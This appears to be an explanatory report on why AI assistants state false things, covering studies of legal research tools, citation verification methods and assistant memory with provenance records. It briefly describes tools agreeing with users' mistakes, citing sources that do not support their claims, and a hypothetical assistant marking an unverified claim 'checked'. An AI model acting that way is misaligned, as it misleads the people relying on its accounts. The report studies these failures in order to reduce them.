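GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 got most of the benefit from a set of relevant pages, even when they had to choose among them. A search can therefore replace much of the missing record for claims that public sources can settle. The weaker models relied more on being given the passage. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of search, because the researchers made sure that the extracts included the deciding passage. It may also overstate the value of a log, which would list what the software fetched but not identify the passage that settles the question.

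In fluent prose, a wrong date reads like a right one even if a log exists. People who don't open a visible link are unlikely to open a log file, so the log would have to change what they see, for example by marking each sentence that has no source. Even then, a sentence with an irrelevant source would look better supported than a true sentence without one.

A log would also save only the time spent finding a page. Someone would still have to read the page and decide whether it supports the claim. *VeriTrail* (2025) shows that this can be difficult even with the sources at hand. Five people received the articles relevant to each claim, and their agreement on whether the articles supported it was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.68 for claims where none of them reported any uncertainty. Some disagreements were mistakes, but others came from reasonable differences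 in how people read the claim or the evidence.

When a model repeats a widespread myth, even a perfect record of its training data would only lead a checker to real pages that make the same claim.

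## What retrieval, citations and memory change

Developers have added retrieval, citations and memory to their products, and each has reduced errors, in some tests to almost none. But many of the remaining errors occur when the right source is already in the context, or when the memory itself contains the false statement. A lack of sources and memory therefore explains only some of the false statements models make.

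### Where retrieval can go wrong

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval. Their examples illustrate how an error can enter during the search, the choice of source, the reading or the writing.

Search software often turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together for texts with similar meanings, and then fetches the documents closest to the question. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, LexisNexis's chatbot Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues think the search returned it because the plaintiff was called William Luther and the text used the word "judge" nine times.

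A document can match the question closely and still not apply. Legal databases keep decisions that later courts have overruled, and a rule from one state may not hold in another. Lexis+ AI presented the rule from *Arturo D.* as current law and cited the decision that had overruled it.

A model can misread a passage even when the right one is in its context. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, generated the claim that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in content they made in the online game Second Life. In the cited passage, the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game.

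Finally, the model can write something that no document contains. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, apparently because the search had found a 1996 court decision on the subject. Magesh and colleagues also suspect that this tool writes its text first and then adds citations, leaving out any case that its database flags as overruled. Some statements based on overruled cases therefore had no citation, so the claims most likely to be false were the hardest to check.

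### How often legal research tools hallucinated

Magesh and colleagues registered their 202 questions in advance, so they couldn't choose questions that the tools had already failed. Eighty covered general legal research, including bar exam practice questions. Another 70 concerned law that had changed or differs between courts, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach solar panels.

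The researchers tested the tools between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information, or if it was correct but cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. An additional grader independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

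| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, out of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 18% | 47% |

The study's headline range of 17% to 33% is the share of all questions that got hallucinated answers, including questions a tool didn't fully answer in the total. For Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, nearly half of the complete answers were hallucinated, as the last column shows. But the tool searches only articles by in-house lawyers and often gave no complete answer, which lowers its rate over all questions to about that of Lexis+ AI.

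Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain a mistake. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's with the same error rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination. Length therefore explains a little under half of the difference between their hallucination rates.

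All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents, so retrieval helped. However, direct answers from Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Magesh and colleagues looked for likely causes by comparing each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. They could assign more than one cause to an answer.

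| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| A source that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A better search might have prevented up to half of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, but far fewer of Westlaw's. Westlaw's search results often looked relevant, but the model still drew the wrong conclusion from them. These errors are strong evidence that a missing source is only one cause of hallucination. These estimates are approximate because outsiders could see which documents a tool fetched but not which passages the model received.

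Retrieval has worked better on some other tasks, including HalluHard's research questions and Hu and colleagues' test of choosing between two scientists. A scientist's profile that states the deciding fact is much easier to use than a series of court decisions that partly contradict one another.

### Newer evidence on legal tools

The 2024 results don't give an error rate for today's products. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and didn't claim to measure the rate in everyday legal work. LexisNexis told Law360 that its own data suggested a much lower rate (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*). According to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), Thomson Reuters made a similar claim about its internal tests, and the 2024 study covers neither LexisNexis's Protégé nor the version of CoCounsel that Westlaw released in August 2025. These objections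 are reasonable, but outsiders can't check a company's internal figures unless it publishes them.

The benchmarking company Vals AI published a newer comparison in October 2025. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that lawyers and four AI products answered 210 research questions. The lawyers scored 71% for accuracy, ChatGPT 80%, and the legal tools Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage between 79% and 81%. On a separate measure of whether answers cited reliable, relevant sources, the legal tools averaged 76% and ChatGPT 70%. Access to legal databases evidently improved the citations more than the answers.

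Some tools occasionally gave no answer, so an accuracy of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of the answers were hallucinated. The test also provides little evidence about the products in the earlier study, because Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. A third large provider, vLex, withdrew before publication. In August 2026, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) still cited the finding from Magesh and colleagues that about one query in six produced an error.

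Court cases confirm that the problem persists, but they can't show how common it is. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal court's October 2026 review of filings whose author admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

### Links, quotations and sufficient passages

A link to a source shows only that the source exists. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and its links generally led to real documents. But Magesh and colleagues observe that, by that standard, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, even where the case was irrelevant, and never hallucinate.

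A quotation gives a reader more to check, and ordinary software can test whether the words appear in the source. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer who had used CoCounsel for briefs in a criminal appeal evidently skipped this check. The briefs cited real cases, but according to LLRX, the court found false quotations and misleading arguments. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) reports that the court removed him from the case and denied him payment for the appeal.

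An accurate quotation can still mislead. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land without permission and cited a decision that discusses the law but also strikes it down. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should judge whether a source supports the specific claim, given the date, the jurisdiction and the court.

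Symbols that mark a source as reliable have the same weakness. In a trial before the main study, Lexis+ AI gave the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* beside a symbol indicating that *Reynolds* was still good law. The symbol was correct, but the answer relied on that case's description of *Casey*. A lawyer who trusted the symbol would have been more confident in a false answer.

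Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, propose a stricter test of a citation, which is whether the cited passage is enough to produce the answer on its own. Suppose a model *L* reads a text *T* and answers a question *Q*. A passage *P* from the text counts as verifiable provenance if

$$L(P,Q)\equiv L(T,Q)$$

where ≡ means that the two answers say the same thing. The passage is minimal if removing any sentence from it changes the answer.

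One use for citations is a database of police records. Journalists want to search more than 3,500 cases for the names of officers who used force, and a single file can be 35 pages long. If a model can cite the two or three sentences that support a name, a journalist can check it without reading the rest of the file.

Lin and colleagues found that models often pointed to the wrong sentences when asked which ones supported a given answer. They numbered every sentence in scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, contracts and medical texts, then had models select the supporting sentences. The selected sentences reproduced the answer in 74% of cases for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. They write that roughly half of the passages failed, but these figures give failure rates of 26% to 47%. The models are old, so newer ones may do better.

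Their alternative, BLIP, searches for a sufficient passage by trial and error. It divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by similarity to the question and answer. It adds them in that order until the model gives the original answer, switching to a faster search if many blocks are needed. Then it deletes sentences in growing batches, restoring any batch whose removal changes the answer, until it can't remove another sentence.

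The result averaged between 3% and 11% of the text across five sets of documents. Finding it took 4 to 10 seconds and cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question, which more than doubled the total cost. The simpler method of deleting one sentence at a time took over two hours on a full scientific paper and cost more than 100 times as much as the answer.

BLIP's passages reproduced the answer every time because the method keeps only passages that pass this test. Passing doesn't make an answer true, since a model that misreads the full text may misread the short passage in the same way. In one example, a model asked when a paper was published could give the right year after seeing only an entry for a different paper in its reference list. A model that already has the answer in its weights might also repeat it after reading almost any passage, so the test can't prove that the answer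 came from the source.

Eight people who tried BLIP rated its passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary similarity search. They judged BLIP's passages to have the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with 21% for the search. These ratings are encouraging, but they don't establish that people caught more wrong answers.

### How an assistant remembers

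An assistant with memory usually stores text notes outside the model. During or after a conversation, a model selects what to keep and writes the notes, which software may later merge into a summary. When the user asks something new, the software searches the notes and adds the best matches to the context. The model remains stateless, but it receives notes from earlier conversations.

Notes can preserve a mistake as easily as a correction. Suppose a model writes that Adam Kalai was probably born on 3 July but that it hasn't confirmed the date. A summary might shorten this to "Kalai's birthday: 3 July". When the model receives that note in a chat the following month, nothing in it indicates that the date was a guess.

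In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They warn that an old summary can override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher, and that merging notes may delete the exact date or identifier a later task needs. The works they reviewed focus more on storing and finding notes than on checking, correcting or deleting them. They call validation "the missing gate" and rollback (undoing a bad note and its effects) "the rarest capability".

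Checking material before storing it seems to help. The literature-review system built by Zhang and colleagues does this, and although it ran on GPT-4.1, it beat newer models that had an academic search tool. It scored 98% for how fully citations supported its statements, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 86% for Gemini 3, though the system's repeated revisions may explain part of the difference. Only 89% of the system's citations supported the statements they were attached to.

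### Correcting a fact but not its conclusions

Correcting one note doesn't automatically correct other notes that relied on it. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a simulated supply-chain assistant. In each of 50 runs, the assistant received 24 invented facts, six of them wrong. It answered yes-or-no questions as the facts arrived and stored its conclusions. Twenty steps after each fact arrived, the software checked it and replaced it if it was wrong.

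The researchers then asked 462 questions for which the memory contained both the corrected fact and an outdated conclusion. The assistant answered 90.7% correctly. Accuracy rose to 99.6% when they deleted the outdated conclusion, and to 99.1% when they replaced it with an unrelated statement of the same length, so the lower accuracy came from the conclusion's content rather than the extra text.

This is direct evidence that a stored error can cause later ones, although the assistant usually used the corrected fact successfully. The damage also grew when the check came later, because the assistant had more time to draw conclusions from the wrong fact.

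To repair such a memory, software needs a record of which facts each conclusion relied on. It can then follow the links from a corrected fact, withdraw the affected conclusions and ask the model to work them out again. Recording every fact the model consulted would be safest, but it leads to unnecessary work. Suppose a delivery counts as late if either the port or the road is closed, and the memory lists both as closed. If the port turns out to be open, the model would have to work out the conclusion again, even though the closed road still makes the delivery late.

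Chae and colleagues asked a model to record only the facts that materially supported each conclusion. With chains of five reasoning steps, these records linked a corrected fact to only half of the conclusions that had used it. But at every chain length tested, they linked it to 95% to 100% of the conclusions that the correction made wrong. Random records with the same number of links included links to about two-thirds of these. The model's records worked because they nearly always included enough facts to establish the conclusion on their own, which is close to the idea behind BLIP's sufficient passages.

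On five-step chains, GPT-5.6 Luna as the assistant gave about one wrong final answer per run without repair. The model's records reduced this to one in every ten runs, and complete records reduced it to one in every 25. With selective records, the assistant also reworked 44% to 57% fewer conclusions in live runs. It could avoid much less rework on another test, where it had to look up one fact to find the next, because every link in the chain was essential.

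The simulation's scheduled check always identified the wrong facts and supplied the right ones. This is the hardest part, and real assistants seldom have such a check. Their notes also contain vaguer claims than the simulation's yes-or-no facts, so it may be harder to tell which notes support which conclusions.

### A stored claim that turns out to be false

Suppose a school uses an assistant to help choose water filters. The assistant reads in a supplier's brochure that filter F is certified for drinking water, but the certificate covers a different model. The table compares a memory that stores only text with one that also stores sources, dates, checks and links between notes.

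| Date | Text only | Text with a provenance record |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March: the assistant reads the brochure | Stores "Filter F is certified for drinking water" | Stores the same text with "source: supplier's brochure, read 3 March, not checked" |
| 10 March: the school asks which filter to use | Stores "Use filter F in the kitchens" | Stores the same text with "relies on: certification note" |
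| 2 June: a teacher finds the mistake and tells the assistant | Adds "Filter F is not certified" and keeps both old notes | Marks the certification note as false and withdraws the kitchen note |
| 9 June: the school asks for an order list | May find the kitchen note and include filter F | Works out the recommendation again without the false claim |

In the text-only memory, even a search for every note about certification would miss the kitchen note, because that note doesn't mention certification. The link in the provenance record solves this problem if the assistant stored the link. Creating these links can take an extra model call for each conclusion.

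The record is also useful before anyone finds the mistake. "Not checked" could prompt the assistant to warn the school on 10 March or to look up the certificate. The date could prompt a new check if certificates expire every year. Neither field shows whether the claim is true, so the school would still need to check the certifier's own register.

The same field could do harm if the assistant filled it in carelessly. If it had reread the brochure and changed "not checked" to "checked", the false claim would have been more convincing, and the teacher might never have looked for the certificate.
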